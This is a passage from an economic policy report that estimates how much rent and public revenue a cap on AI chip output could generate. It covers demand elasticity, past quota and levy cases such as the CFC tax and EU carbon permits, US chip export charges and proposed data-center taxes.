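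The inferred elasticity can change for reasons unrelated to buyers. Nvidia's margin is expected to fall to 71 or 72 percent this quarter, which would put the elasticity at 1.4, but the cause is higher costs. The formula also requires the cost of one more chip, while accounting costs are an average over everything a company sells. For the B200, Epoch AI's cost model gives a margin of 82 percent and an elasticity of 1.22.

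### Signs that Nvidia charges too little

The formula assumes that Nvidia charges the price that maximizes its profit, but its executives say otherwise. In February 2024, when supply was short, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told analysts, "We allocate fairly" (Robison 2024). In an April 2026 interview, he said Nvidia fills orders in the order they arrive, customers whose data centers are not ready may have to wait, and quoted prices do not rise with demand (SemiWiki).

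South (2026), in *CEO Jensen Huang Says NVIDIA ‘Never’ Sells Chips to the Highest Bidder*, describes this as giving up short-term profit to keep customers, who need predictable costs to plan data centers worth billions of dollars. Nvidia has an interest in telling its customers that it treats them fairly, but some of those customers also face a shortage. Alphabet and Amazon said in the summer of 2026 that they could not meet demand for computing, and Amazon expected the same in 2027, according to the remarks Tunguz quotes.

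How a parts shortage affects the inference depends on whether Nvidia charges as much as buyers will pay for the chips it can make. If it does, the elasticity must be above 1.33, since otherwise Nvidia would not want to sell more. A cap would then reduce its profit by more than an estimate based on its margin. Nvidia clearly does want to sell more. Its supply commitments more than tripled in two quarters, according to Tom's Hardware, although the latest increase was mostly for memory.

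If Nvidia charges less than buyers would pay, we can infer almost nothing about elasticity from its margin. Suppose it sells a chip for $35,000 but could sell the same number at $50,000. With an elasticity of 1.33, halving output would raise the price buyers would pay from $50,000 to about $84,000. Revenue would be 20 percent higher than at today's $35,000 price, even though cutting output should lower revenue when elasticity is above one. Cloud companies and AI developers already receive the $15,000 per chip that Nvidia forgoes, and a levy of that amount could collect it without any cap.

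The size of this gap is uncertain. Rents for Nvidia's B300 have risen more than 60 percent since its introduction, according to Observer. If buyers expected the increase to last, a chip would be worth about 60 percent more than when Nvidia set its price, but only about 15 percent more if they expected it to last for one year out of four. Nvidia reportedly plans to raise server prices by more than 15 percent in early 2027, which is close to the lower figure.

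Other evidence suggests the opposite. Observer notes that some of Nvidia's customers need its financial backing to buy its equipment. A company with more orders than chips should not have to finance its buyers, and generous financing amounts to a discount. But Nvidia may have a strategic reason to offer it, since its largest customers design their own chips and it would benefit from having others to sell to.

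### One company's elasticity and the market's

Even if the elasticity of 1.33 is right for Nvidia, it is too high for the market as a whole. When Nvidia raises its prices, some buyers stop buying and others switch to competitors. Google, for example, sells systems built on its own AI chips, and those sales contributed to the 103 percent growth in its cloud revenue in the third quarter of 2026. A cap that covered every maker would prevent that switching, because competitors could not produce more either.

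If competitors' chips are close substitutes for Nvidia's, the two elasticities are related by

market elasticity = share × Nvidia's elasticity − (1 − share) × competitors' supply elasticity

Here the share is Nvidia's part of the market, and the supply elasticity is the percentage by which competitors increase output when the price rises by one percent. Nvidia has about four-fifths of the combined sales that Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD report for data centers and AI products. If competitors cannot increase their output, the market elasticity is 1.07. The market elasticity falls to 0.87 if their supply elasticity is 1, and to 0.67 if their supply elasticity is 2.

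Nvidia's competitors buy from the same memory makers and packaging plants as it does, so they could not expand quickly today. But Nvidia probably sets prices with later years in mind, when customers could have built more of their own chips. That would also explain why it does not charge more during a shortage, since the price that maximizes this year's profit might lose it customers for a decade.

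Given the B200's production cost, a small cut in output raises the supply chain's total rent if the market elasticity is below about 1.08. All three market elasticities are below that, although at 1.07 the gain would be negligible. A cap on the whole industry could therefore create rent even if Nvidia already charges the price that maximizes its own profit.

### A plausible range

For a cap that covers all makers and lasts several years, a market elasticity between 0.5 and 1.3 is plausible, and about 0.9 fits the evidence best. That value is close to the estimates that account for Nvidia's competitors and somewhat higher than the token studies suggest for chips, which allows for buyers economizing over time. At 0.9, halving the supply of chips would slightly more than double the price and raise chip revenue by 8 percent.

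At an elasticity of 0.5, the price would quadruple and revenue would double, while at 1.3 revenue would fall by about 15 percent. The formula probably exaggerates the possible gain, because it assumes that buyers respond to the fourth doubling of the price as they did to the first. At four times today's price, chips would make up most of a data center's cost, and buyers would have strong reasons to use smaller models, keep old chips running and abandon their least valuable uses. A forecast for a deep cap should therefore use a higher elasticity than one for a shallow cap.

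## How much of a quota's value governments have collected

A cap's public revenue depends on the size of the rent and the share of it that the government collects. Governments that limited cars, clothing, chemicals and carbon emissions have collected anywhere from none to most of the rent. The United States has also tried twice to charge for AI chips that its own export rules had kept out of China.

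### Washington's share of chip sales to China

An export license for a restricted chip works much like a quota, because its holder can sell to buyers who have few alternatives. In April 2025 the US government banned sales of Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 AI chips to China. That August both companies agreed to pay 15 percent of their Chinese revenue from the chips in return for licenses. President Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to Fortune's *‘We negotiated a little deal’* (2025).

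RCR Wireless' *US government to take 15% cut of AI chip sales to China* cites a New York Times estimate that the deal could raise up to $2 billion a year, based on past sales, which would require about $13 billion of annual sales. Nvidia sold only about $60 million of H20s under the licenses, and AMD reported roughly $390 million of MI308 sales to China in the last quarter of 2025. Fifteen percent of both comes to $68 million, or about 3 percent of one year's forecast. Even that sum is uncertain, because Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in August 2025 that Washington expected a payment but had published no regulation requiring one (Fortune, 2025).

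The legal basis for the payments was weak. The US Constitution provides that "No Tax or Duty shall be laid on Articles exported from any State." The Tax Policy Center, a Washington research group, considers them an export tax and doubts that they were voluntary, since the companies could not get licenses without paying. In 1998 the Supreme Court struck down a harbor charge on exported cargo because it rose with the cargo's value and not with the cost of the service. A share of sales revenue has the same defect. The 2018 export control law also bars the government from charging a fee to process a license application.

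These objections would probably not block a levy that applied to all capped chips rather than only to exports. Most AI chips come from TSMC's plants in Taiwan, and the clause would not cover a charge that Taiwan collected there.

### The 25 percent tariff

In December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, this time for 25 percent of the revenue. The US government collects the money through an import tariff. According to Techzine's *US introduces AI chip tariffs and skims revenue from Nvidia and AMD*, industry sources said officials chose a tariff because it is easier to defend in court than direct payments.

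The tariff took effect on January 15, 2026, under Section 232, a trade law that allows import duties on national security grounds. It applies to chips within two narrow bands of processing performance and memory bandwidth, which roughly match the H200 and AMD's MI325X, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026). Chips intended for use in the United States are exempt, as White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains. Exporters cannot avoid the tariff by shipping chips directly from Taiwan to China, because the export license requires an inspection in the United States first. Importers cannot reclaim the duty, according to Livingston International's *U.S. imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors*.

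For months the tariff raised almost nothing. By late April 2026 Nvidia had no revenue from licensed H200s and did not know whether China would let any in. In July Jeffrey Kessler, a US commerce official, said only a "very small quantity" had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to Chinese customers in the quarter ending October 25. In November Kress announced that shipments had stopped and gave no reason (The Business Times, *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*).

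A 25 percent duty on $2.4 billion would be $600 million. Washington has therefore collected at most about $670 million in 15 months from the duty and the 15 percent deal combined. At the forecast rate of $2 billion a year, it would have collected $2.5 billion.

The true figure could be much lower, because customs officers normally charge duty on the price the importer paid. If Nvidia's American arm buys the chips from a contract manufacturer for a quarter of what Chinese customers pay, the duty would be $150 million instead of $600 million. At a gross margin of 75 percent before the duty, that would reduce the duty from a third of Nvidia's gross profit on the sales to 8 percent. A levy on capped chips would have the same weakness if it were charged on the price one part of the supply chain pays another.

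The number of chips sold mattered more than the rate. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, and each could reportedly buy up to 100,000 chips. At an assumed $20,000 a chip, the duty on a million H200s would have been up to $5 billion. But Beijing wanted its companies to use Chinese chips and restricted imports. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that licensed buyers had to keep most of their chips outside the mainland. Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter. That is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, because 600,000 chips would be worth several times the $2.4 billion it reported.

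The China sales are an imperfect model for a worldwide cap, which would leave buyers fewer alternatives. But they show that a second government can reduce the revenue without changing the rate.

### Cars from Japan

In 1981 Japan agreed, under American pressure, to limit its car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year. It raised the limit to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and ended it in 1994. Japan's trade ministry divided the quota among carmakers, mainly according to past sales, and charged them nothing for it.

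*How Costly Is Protectionism?* (Feenstra, 1992) gathers estimates of the rent from American import limits around 1985. The estimates for cars ranged from $2.2 billion to $7.9 billion a year, or about $1,000 to $3,400 for each car under the 1985 limit. The range is wide partly because carmakers responded to the limit on the number of cars by sending larger and better-equipped models, and economists disagree about how much of the price increase was due to those improvements.

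Neither government collected any of the rent through a levy or auction. Japanese carmakers kept most of it, and their American dealers took some by charging more than the list price. Japan's tax authorities received a share through ordinary corporate tax.

The United States could have imposed its own quota and auctioned it, but Japan would then have had little reason to cooperate. Leaving the rent with Japanese companies made the limit acceptable to them. Countries that host chip firms might ask that those firms keep the rent in exchange for joining a cap.

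Production outside the limit also reduced the quota's value. Honda, Nissan and Toyota built cars in American factories, and those cars did not count toward the quota. The South Korean company Hyundai entered the market in 1986. By the early 1990s Japanese exports were below the limit, so the right to export was worth little.

### Hong Kong's textile quotas

From 1974 to 2004, an international agreement called the Multi-Fibre Arrangement let rich countries limit clothing and textile imports from each exporting country. Hong Kong's government gave its quotas for free to companies that had exported before and let them sell the quotas to one another. Economists could see from the selling price what the right to export was worth, whereas for cars they had to infer it.

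Morris Morkre, an economist at the US Federal Trade Commission, used these prices in *Import Quotas on Textiles* (1984). He estimated that the rent on Hong Kong's clothing exports to the United States was $218 million in 1980, or 23 percent of their value. Hong Kong's government collected nothing from the quotas themselves. Even if companies had paid its profits tax of about 17 percent on the whole rent, it would have collected only $37 million.

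Most of the rest went to companies that held quotas because they had exported years earlier. Some stopped making clothes and earned their income by selling their quotas. A secondary market therefore moves permits to the companies that value them most but does not raise the share of the value that the government collects. The government can raise that share only by charging for permits when it first issues them, and Hong Kong issued its quotas for free.

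Buyers may have kept part of the rent too. Krishna, Erzan and Tan found signs in *Rent Sharing in the Multi-Fibre Arrangement* (1994) that American importers paid less for Hong Kong clothing than they would have in a competitive market. AI chips also have a few large buyers, with public cloud companies and the biggest consumer internet firms accounting for about half of Nvidia's data-center revenue. If these companies were the main bidders for quotas, they could keep the auction price down by bidding cautiously, even without colluding.

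### The American tax on ozone-depleting chemicals

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 capped output of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans that destroy the ozone layer. The United States gave free production allowances to a handful of chemical companies, based on their output in 1986. In 1988 the Environmental Protection Agency estimated that scarcity could bring them windfall profits of $1.8 billion to $7.2 billion by 2000.

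Congress responded with a tax. From January 1990 producers and importers paid $1.37 a pound on the most common CFCs, which had sold for less than a dollar, and the rate reached $5.35 in 1995. Rates for other chemicals depended on how much each damaged the ozone layer. The tax raised about $2.9 billion in its first five fiscal years, which is within the range of the expected windfall. The share of the windfall that the tax captured can't be calculated from these two sums, because they cover different years and governments later moved up the end of production.

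Production levels are better evidence that the state took most of the gain. In the early 1990s companies made less than their allowances permitted, so the allowances had little value and the tax rather than the cap was limiting output. Producers still earned ordinary profits, but they earned little scarcity rent on legal sales.

Three features of the US tax on CFCs would suit a levy on AI chips. The tax applied to chemicals that a manufacturer used itself as well as those it sold. It also covered imported products made with CFCs, so foreign manufacturers could not undercut American ones by avoiding it. And whenever the rate rose, dealers had to pay the increase on the stocks they already held. A similar charge on chips in warehouses would discourage companies from stockpiling before a cap began.

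Smuggling was the main source of lost revenue. Industry estimates from the mid-1990s put illegal imports at 10,000 to 20,000 metric tons a year, some of it labeled as recycled to claim an exemption. At the 1995 rate, the unpaid tax would have been about $120 million to $240 million a year, compared with receipts of roughly $600 million. Smuggling may have cost the government between a sixth and a little over a quarter of the tax due. The actual loss was probably smaller, because some buyers of cheap illegal CFCs would not have bought taxed ones.

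### Free and auctioned carbon permits

The European Union has capped carbon emissions from power plants and factories since 2005. Companies must hand in a permit for each ton they emit and can trade permits with one another. Until 2012, governments gave away more than 95 percent of the permits.

Power companies raised their prices anyway, because burning coal used up permits they could have sold. Sijm, Neuhoff and Chen estimated in *CO2 Cost Pass-Through and Windfall Profits in the Power Sector* (2006) that German and Dutch generators passed on 60 to 100 percent of the value of their permits. A 2008 study for the environmental group WWF predicted windfall profits of €23 billion to €71 billion for power companies in five countries between 2008 and 2012. Permit prices then fell sharply in the recession, so the actual windfall was probably near or below the low end of that range.

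In 2013 the EU began requiring most power companies to buy their permits at auction. Customers had already been paying for the permits, so the change mainly moved the rent from shareholders to governments. Auctions raised about €44 billion in 2023.

However, governments still gave away about as many permits as they sold that year, so they collected only about half of the permits' value. The free permits went mainly to manufacturers that compete with producers outside Europe, such as makers of steel, cement and chemicals, because the EU feared they would move abroad. Power companies were less able to move, because their customers need electricity from nearby plants. In 2026 the EU started to charge for the carbon emitted in making some imports, and it plans to end free permits by 2034 for the industries this charge covers.

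### What would lower the capture rate for AI chips

In these cases, governments lost the most money when they gave quotas away, and chip firms would probably demand free quotas. If governments allocated quotas by past sales, as Japan and Hong Kong did, Nvidia would receive around four-fifths of the quotas for the three American designers, so it would have much to gain from lobbying for this rule. Selling the quotas from the start would be easier than taking them back later. The EU took eight years to start charging power companies for emissions permits, and it still gives free permits to other industries.

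Smuggling should be a smaller problem than it was for CFCs, which many countries made and smugglers could hide in ordinary gas cylinders. Smugglers have moved many restricted chips across borders but have not made any, so a charge collected at TSMC's packaging plants would apply even to chips that traders later smuggled to China. The bigger risk is production outside the agreement, especially by Huawei and its suppliers if China did not join.

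Because there are few makers, few states could undercut the rate. Carmakers could build plants in new countries within a few years, but building a rival to TSMC's packaging lines and the chip plants that supply them would take much longer. But this concentration gives Taiwan unusual power, since it could refuse to collect the levy or demand to keep the money. South Korea could make similar demands because its companies make most of the memory. Such disputes would affect who received the revenue more than how much companies paid, though they could lower the rate if governments settled them by exempting their own firms.

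The CFC tax covered chemicals that companies used themselves, and the European system charges for each ton of carbon whether or not the company sells the product. A charge per unit of computing capacity would likewise cover the chips that Google and Amazon make for their own use.

A charge on capacity would also prevent companies from reducing what they owe by disguising part of the price. Nvidia has guaranteed up to $105 billion in payments on a data-center complex in Ohio, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). The complex will use only Nvidia's equipment, under 20-year leases with OpenAI. In the quarter ending in April 2026, Nvidia also invested $18.6 billion in private companies and infrastructure funds, including AI developers that may use its chips. A company with such ties could charge less for chips and take the difference as a guarantee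 fee or as shares in the customer. This would reduce the revenue from a percentage levy on sales, but not from a charge on capacity.

Long-term contracts are a more serious problem for chips than they were in any of the four earlier cases. In the first year of the invented example above, sellers received only 47 percent of the rent the cap created. Rules that let governments collect from the customers' share would be easier to arrange before a cap took effect, while sellers and customers both still expected to share the cost.

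### Low, middle and high capture rates

The next table applies three capture rates to one B200 under a cap that halved output. With a demand elasticity of 0.9, the price would rise from $35,000 to about $75,600. After production costs of $2,700, the rent would be $72,900 per chip, compared with $32,300 today. The last column assumes that chip firms keep everything the state does not collect.

| Capture rate | Public revenue per chip | Rent left per chip | Industry's total rent compared with today |
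|---|---|---|---|
| Low, 10% | $7,300 | $65,600 | 102% |
| Middle, 50% | $36,500 | $36,500 | 56% |
| High, 80% | $58,300 | $14,600 | 23% |

The low rate applies if governments give away most of the quotas under a cap, or if a levy has wide exemptions and a low taxable value. Europe collected less than 5 percent of its quotas' value before 2013, and the American tariff may have taken as little as 8 percent of Nvidia's gross profit on the chips it covered. At 10 percent, the chip industry as a whole would be about as well off as without a cap, so its companies would have little reason to oppose one.

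The middle rate assumes that governments take most of the cap-induced rent and leave the existing rent alone. In this example, cap-induced rent is 56 percent of the total, or about 50 percent after a tenth of it is lost to contracts and evasion. Europe now collects a similar share of the value of its permits, although for a different reason. The middle rate suits only a deep cap, because if output fell by 10 percent, cap-induced rent would be only 12 percent of the total, and governments would have to take existing rent as well to collect half. The rate would also start lower, at about 26 percent if governments took all of the 47 percent of cap-induced rent that sellers received in the first year.

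The high rate would require a charge on computing capacity at the packaging plant, with China taking part and no exemption for chips that companies make for their own use. The rate allows for losses of about a fifth, similar to the estimates for smuggled CFCs. Companies could probably afford the charge. Nvidia's operating expenses are about $2,800 for each $35,000 of sales, or $5,600 per chip if it sold half as many, well below the $14,600 per chip it would have left. But the industry would lose more than three-quarters of its present rent, and its home governments would have to accept that.

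All three rates exclude corporate tax, which governments collect on the remaining profit. Nvidia's effective tax rate was 16.6 percent in the quarter ending in April 2026, close to TSMC's, so a deductible levy would reduce its income tax by a similar proportion of the levy.

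## Revenue estimates under different caps

Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, so its latest quarter is a good starting point for an estimate. Its data-center sales that quarter, annualized, were $430 billion. At a gross margin of about 75 percent, those products cost about $108 billion to produce and leave a rent of $323 billion.

### Nvidia's rent under four caps

Suppose a cap cuts output by 30 percent, which lowers production costs to $75 billion. If the price elasticity of demand is 1, the price rises by 43 percent, sales stay at $430 billion and the rent grows to $355 billion. If the elasticity is 0.5, the price doubles, sales reach about $615 billion and the rent grows to $540 billion.

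If Nvidia's sales grow by 75 percent next fiscal year, as it forecasts, and chip prices stay the same, freezing the number of chips at this year's level would cut next year's output by 43 percent.

A freeze on computing capacity would remove more than a freeze on spending, because chips improve. Epoch AI finds that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more performance each year (90 percent confidence interval, 36 to 66 percent). With 75 percent more spending, buyers would therefore get 2.6 times as much capacity next year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) reports similar growth of 2.5 times a year. Holding capacity at today's level would remove 62 percent of what buyers would otherwise get next year.

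The table gives Nvidia's rent in billions of dollars a year. The two freezes have been in place for a year, so their "no cap" figure includes a year of growth.

| Cap | No cap | Elasticity 0.5 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.33 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cut by 30% | 323 | 540 | 372 | 355 | 318 | 285 |
| Output cut by 50% | 323 | 807 | 411 | 377 | 308 | 251 |
| Number of chips frozen | 565 | 1,210 | 694 | 646 | 547 | 462 |
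| Computing capacity frozen | 565 | 1,892 | 766 | 681 | 521 | 394 |

At an elasticity of 0.9, which best fits the evidence on demand, all four caps increase the rent by 15 to 36 percent, while at 1.33 all four reduce it. The figures for 0.5 are probably too high, especially for the freeze on capacity, because they imply that buyers would pay almost seven times the uncapped price for each unit of computing.

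The $430 billion also includes networking equipment. According to Epoch AI, computing products brought in $111.0 billion of Nvidia's $131.4 billion in reported data-center revenue from February to October 2025. If the share is similar now, leaving out networking would lower every figure in the table by about 15 percent.

### The whole supply chain

Nvidia, Broadcom and AMD together sell about $531 billion of data-center and AI products a year. Adding $20 billion for what cloud companies save by designing their own chips makes $551 billion. The designers spend about $145 billion on production, but about half of that is profit for their suppliers, so production costs the supply chain as a whole about $73 billion. Subtracting that cost leaves a current rent of about $478 billion a year.

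This is more than the best guess of $400 billion for existing rent because it does not deduct research, overheads and a normal return on factories. Chip firms would have to pay for these, at about $70 billion a year, out of whatever rent the state left them.

The next table shows the chain's rent at an elasticity of 0.9 and the public revenue at the three capture rates drawn from past quotas and levies, in billions of dollars a year.

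| Cap | Total rent | Revenue at 10% | Revenue at 50% | Revenue at 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output cut by 30% | 520 | 50 | 260 | 420 |
| Output cut by 50% | 560 | 55 | 280 | 445 |
| Number of chips frozen, after a year | 955 | 95 | 475 | 760 |
| Computing capacity frozen, after a year | 1,025 | 100 | 510 | 820 |

A 30 percent cut would create about $187 billion in rent, or 36 percent of the total. Governments that collected half of the total would therefore take all of that rent plus about $75 billion of the rent that existed before the cap. With the same cut and the 80 percent rate, the industry would keep about $105 billion, two-thirds of which would go to overheads and normal returns.

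The $20 billion for custom chips may be far too low. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) estimates that by late 2025 Nvidia had sold about half of all AI chips, but its chips provided over 66 percent of the computing capacity in use. If other companies' chips were valued at what Nvidia's customers pay per unit of computing capacity, a year's output of AI chips would be worth about $650 billion, $100 billion more than the total above.

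Comparing chip prices gives a similar estimate. According to Epoch AI's data, in late 2025 each dollar Google paid its suppliers for its TPU v6e bought 2.5 times as much computing performance as a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300. Broadcom's customers spend about $67 billion a year on its AI products. At that ratio, the same capacity from Nvidia would cost them about $100 billion more a year.

Both calculations use theoretical peak performance, which overstates what chips with weaker software or memory do in practice. Nvidia's share of the chips in use may also differ from its share of current sales. But if the $650 billion figure is right, a 30 percent cut would raise $315 billion instead of $260 billion at the 50 percent capture rate.

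### Which assumption matters most

The table's base case assumes a 30 percent cut, an elasticity of 0.9 and a capture rate of 50 percent, which gives revenue of $260 billion a year. Each row changes one of these assumptions and keeps the others.

| Assumption | Range | Public revenue, billions of dollars a year |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 10% to 80% | 50 to 420 |
| Growth in demand before the cap starts | none to 75% | 260 to 455 |
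| Elasticity | 1.3 to 0.5 | 230 to 370 |
| Value of a year's chips without a cap | $465 billion to $650 billion | 220 to 315 |
| Depth of the cut | 10% to 50% | 245 to 280 |
| Production cost | double to half | 235 to 275 |

For a moderate cap, revenue depends most on the capture rate, which governments can control more than anything else in the table except the cap itself. The depth of the cut matters surprisingly little because, at an elasticity near 1, the higher price almost makes up for the drop in chips sold. A government would therefore gain little money from a tighter cap and could choose one for safety reasons alone.

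For a deep cap, the revenue estimate depends more on elasticity than on the share of rent governments collect. If governments froze computing capacity for a year and collected half the rent, they would raise about $360 billion at an elasticity of 1.3 and $1,230 billion at 0.5. Varying the share collected gives a narrower range, from $100 billion to $820 billion.

### Ten years of frozen output

The next table gives Nvidia's rent, in billions of dollars, over a decade in which demand keeps growing, buyers find ways to use fewer chips, and the chips improve. It is based on a simple assumption about each. Without a cap, Nvidia's sales grow by 75 percent in the first year, and the growth rate then halves every year, so sales level off at about $1.5 trillion. The elasticity rises steadily from 0.9 to 1.3 as buyers adapt. Performance per dollar improves by 49 percent a year, and production costs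 fall in step.

| Year | Elasticity | No cap | Number of chips frozen | Computing capacity frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 565 | 695 | 765 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1,010 | 1,190 | 1,210 |
| 7 | 1.17 | 1,095 | 1,115 | 815 |
| 10 | 1.30 | 1,105 | 1,000 | 440 |

Under a freeze on capacity, the rent rises for several years and then falls well below what Nvidia would have earned without a cap. By the tenth year, makers would produce less than one percent of the capacity buyers would otherwise have bought. With an elasticity above 1, such a deep cut reduces spending sharply.

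If buyers never adapted and the elasticity stayed at 0.9, the rent in the tenth year would be about $2.6 trillion, six times as much. A government should therefore not borrow against auction revenue expected many years from now.

The first row has a different weakness, because it ignores the chips already in use. Epoch AI's growth rates imply that the installed stock will reach nearly 60 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, and that makers are now adding about 53 million a year. After one year with production frozen at that rate, the stock would be about 112 million, only 28 percent smaller than the 156 million expected without the cap. If buyers paid only for that year's scarcity, computing would be priced 45 percent higher than without the cap, and Nvidia's rent would be about $345 billion instead of $765 billion. The true figure probably lies between the two, because buyers would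 also pay for scarcity they expected later.

A freeze on output is also much looser than a freeze on total computing power. If chips last five years, constant output of 53 million H100-equivalents a year would eventually bring the world's stock to about 265 million, more than four times the stock at the end of 2026.

The two freezes differ most in their effect on chip design. Under a limit on the number of chips, designers would keep making each chip more powerful. If each chip's power rose 49 percent a year, the capacity sold would still grow more than 50-fold in a decade. Capacity can outgrow the number of chips even within a single quarter. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs rose by about 65 percent between the second and third quarters of 2026, to roughly 800,000 chips, while their computing capacity doubled to 2 million H100-equivalents.

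If capacity is capped, a better chip mostly saves production costs, which are already small compared with the price. Designers would so have less reason to invest in the next generation, and costs might not fall as fast as the table assumes.

Designers could still improve features the limit did not count. According to the same Epoch AI page, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The extra growth came from memory and the connections between chips, as well as arithmetic. If designers could repeat that under a cap, each permitted unit of capacity would do about 77 percent more work after a year. Chip revenue would then be about 6 percent lower at an elasticity of 0.9, because buyers would need less capacity, and about 14 percent higher at an elasticity of 1.3.

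### The gain on chips already in use

Estimating the gain that a charge on new chips would miss requires the number of chips in use and their present value.

By the end of 2025, chip designers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, and about 16 million of them were running, according to Epoch AI. In the last quarter, buyers spent about $60 billion on chips, at roughly $11,300 per H100-equivalent. If sales have grown 2.5-fold a year since then, designers will have sold about 39 million more by the end of 2026. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* does not subtract retired chips, but the stock has grown so fast that retirements make little difference.

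If performance per dollar has improved by another 49 percent, an H100-equivalent now costs about $7,600 new, and the whole stock would cost about $450 billion to replace. Taking off a quarter for age leaves about $340 billion. This estimate is probably low, because it values Google's and Amazon's chips at what those companies paid to have them made.

At an elasticity of 0.9, a 30 percent cut in output raises chip prices by 49 percent, and owners of existing chips gain about $165 billion. A 50 percent cut more than doubles prices, and owners gain about $390 billion. That one-time gain is more than the $280 billion that governments would collect each year from new chips at the middle capture rate. Evidence from past shortages supports price rises of 20 to 160 percent, which would give owners a gain of $70 billion to $540 billion.

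Rental income gives a rough check on the $165 billion gain. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, the host put the yearly cost of renting computing for OpenAI and Anthropic at $10 billion to $13 billion per gigawatt. AI data centers had a capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so renting all of it would cost $300 billion to $390 billion a year. If chips account for half of that, a 49 percent rise in the cost of chips would add about $75 billion to $95 billion a year. Two years of that added income would roughly equal the $165 billion gain. The average data center probably rents for less per gigawatt, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent newer chips than most.

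Most of the gain would go to a few companies. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Epoch AI, so they would gain about $115 billion from a 30 percent cut.

The largest cloud and internet companies are also among the biggest buyers of new chips, accounting for $60.1 billion of Nvidia's $107.6 billion in data-center sales last quarter, according to Tom's Hardware. After a 30 percent cut, they would pay about $80 billion a year more for the chips they could still get. The gain on their old chips would cover the extra cost for almost a year and a half. AI developers that own few chips would have no such protection from higher prices, except where a long contract held down their rent.

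The gain would fade as the old chips aged. According to Epoch AI, half of leading chip designs are no longer used for new frontier models within about 3.9 years of release, but a shortage would give owners a reason to keep old chips running longer.

### Other proposed taxes on AI

Most other proposals to tax AI would raise far less than a levy on capped chips because their tax base is smaller. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, a university policy center, lists options for American governments. Two of the 34 apply directly to chips. One is a tax on computer equipment, which data-center operators would pay, and the other is a tariff or export fee. Others tax tokens, AI revenue or windfall profits.

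Ramzanali points out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI make no profit and so pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on profits would therefore miss these model developers, while a quota auction would reach them indirectly by making them pay more for computing. In 2025, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks, less than a third of what a 30 percent cut in chips would raise at the middle capture rate.

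Most proposals in the US Senate concern data centers. Senator Mark Warner's bill would stop AI data centers from using bonus depreciation, which lets a company deduct the full cost of equipment from its taxable income at once. The Tax Foundation, a research group, estimates that this would raise $29.9 billion over ten years, according to Akin's *Why New Data Center Taxes May Be Closer Than You Think* (2026). The sum is small partly because companies would still deduct the cost, but later.

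Senator Ron Wyden, who will lead the Senate's tax-writing committee from 2027, has drafted a tax on data centers' gross receipts. Mayer Brown's *The Outlook For Data Center Tax Policy In The 120th Congress* (2026) says the draft leaves the rate open but makes it higher for data centers that the largest cloud companies use. Senator Ruben Gallego has proposed a 10 percent tax on data centers' gross revenue.

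The rental figures above suggest that Gallego's 10 percent tax could raise roughly $22 billion to $28 billion a year from AI. About 72 percent of AI computing capacity sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States, according to Epoch AI. If renting all AI computing capacity would cost $300 billion to $390 billion a year, the American share would cost $215 billion to $280 billion. This estimate includes the chips that companies use for their own products, which bring in no rent, and the tax would raise much less if it did not apply to them. The estimate leaves out data centers that do ordinary computing, which the tax would also cover.

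*Taxing Artificial Intelligence* describes a different approach, in Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act. Large AI companies would pay a one-time tax in stock, and a public fund would hold the shares. Because share prices reflect expected profits, this would collect part of many years' rent at once, but a later cap would change the shares' value.

| Proposal | What it taxes | Yearly revenue |
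|---|---|---|
| Levy or quota auction, 30% cut, middle capture rate | New AI chips worldwide, including those that companies make for themselves | About $260 billion |
| Gallego, 10% excise | Gross revenue of American data centers, including non-AI services | About $22–28 billion from AI |
| Wyden, excise | Gross receipts of American data centers | Depends on the rate, still undecided |
| Warner, no bonus depreciation | Early deductions for American AI data centers | About $3 billion |
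| Moreno, 100% excise | State and local incentives that data centers receive | Depends on the incentives |
| Sanders, stock tax | Shares of large AI companies | One payment |

The first row is not directly comparable with the others because it is a worldwide total that governments would have to divide among themselves, and it depends on a cap that none of them has adopted. The American proposals could take effect without a cap or a treaty. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* notes that Congress could also pass a tax through budget reconciliation, which requires only a simple majority in the Senate.

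A data-center tax would reduce the revenue from a cap, because both would take money from the same rent. Suppose an operator expects a chip to bring in $150,000 over its life and to need $75,000 of power, buildings and other equipment. It would pay up to $75,000 for the chip. A 10 percent tax on gross receipts would cost it $15,000, so it would pay at most $60,000 for the chip, and a quota auction would raise up to $15,000 less per chip. But the tax would also apply to chips already in use, so it would collect some of their owners' gain.

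## What the money would have to pay for

If output were cut by 30 percent, a levy would raise about $260 billion a year at the middle capture rate. Verification would probably cost less than a tenth of that. Together, chip firms and their customers would lose more than the levy raised, so governments would have to choose whose losses to cover.

### What existing inspectorates cost

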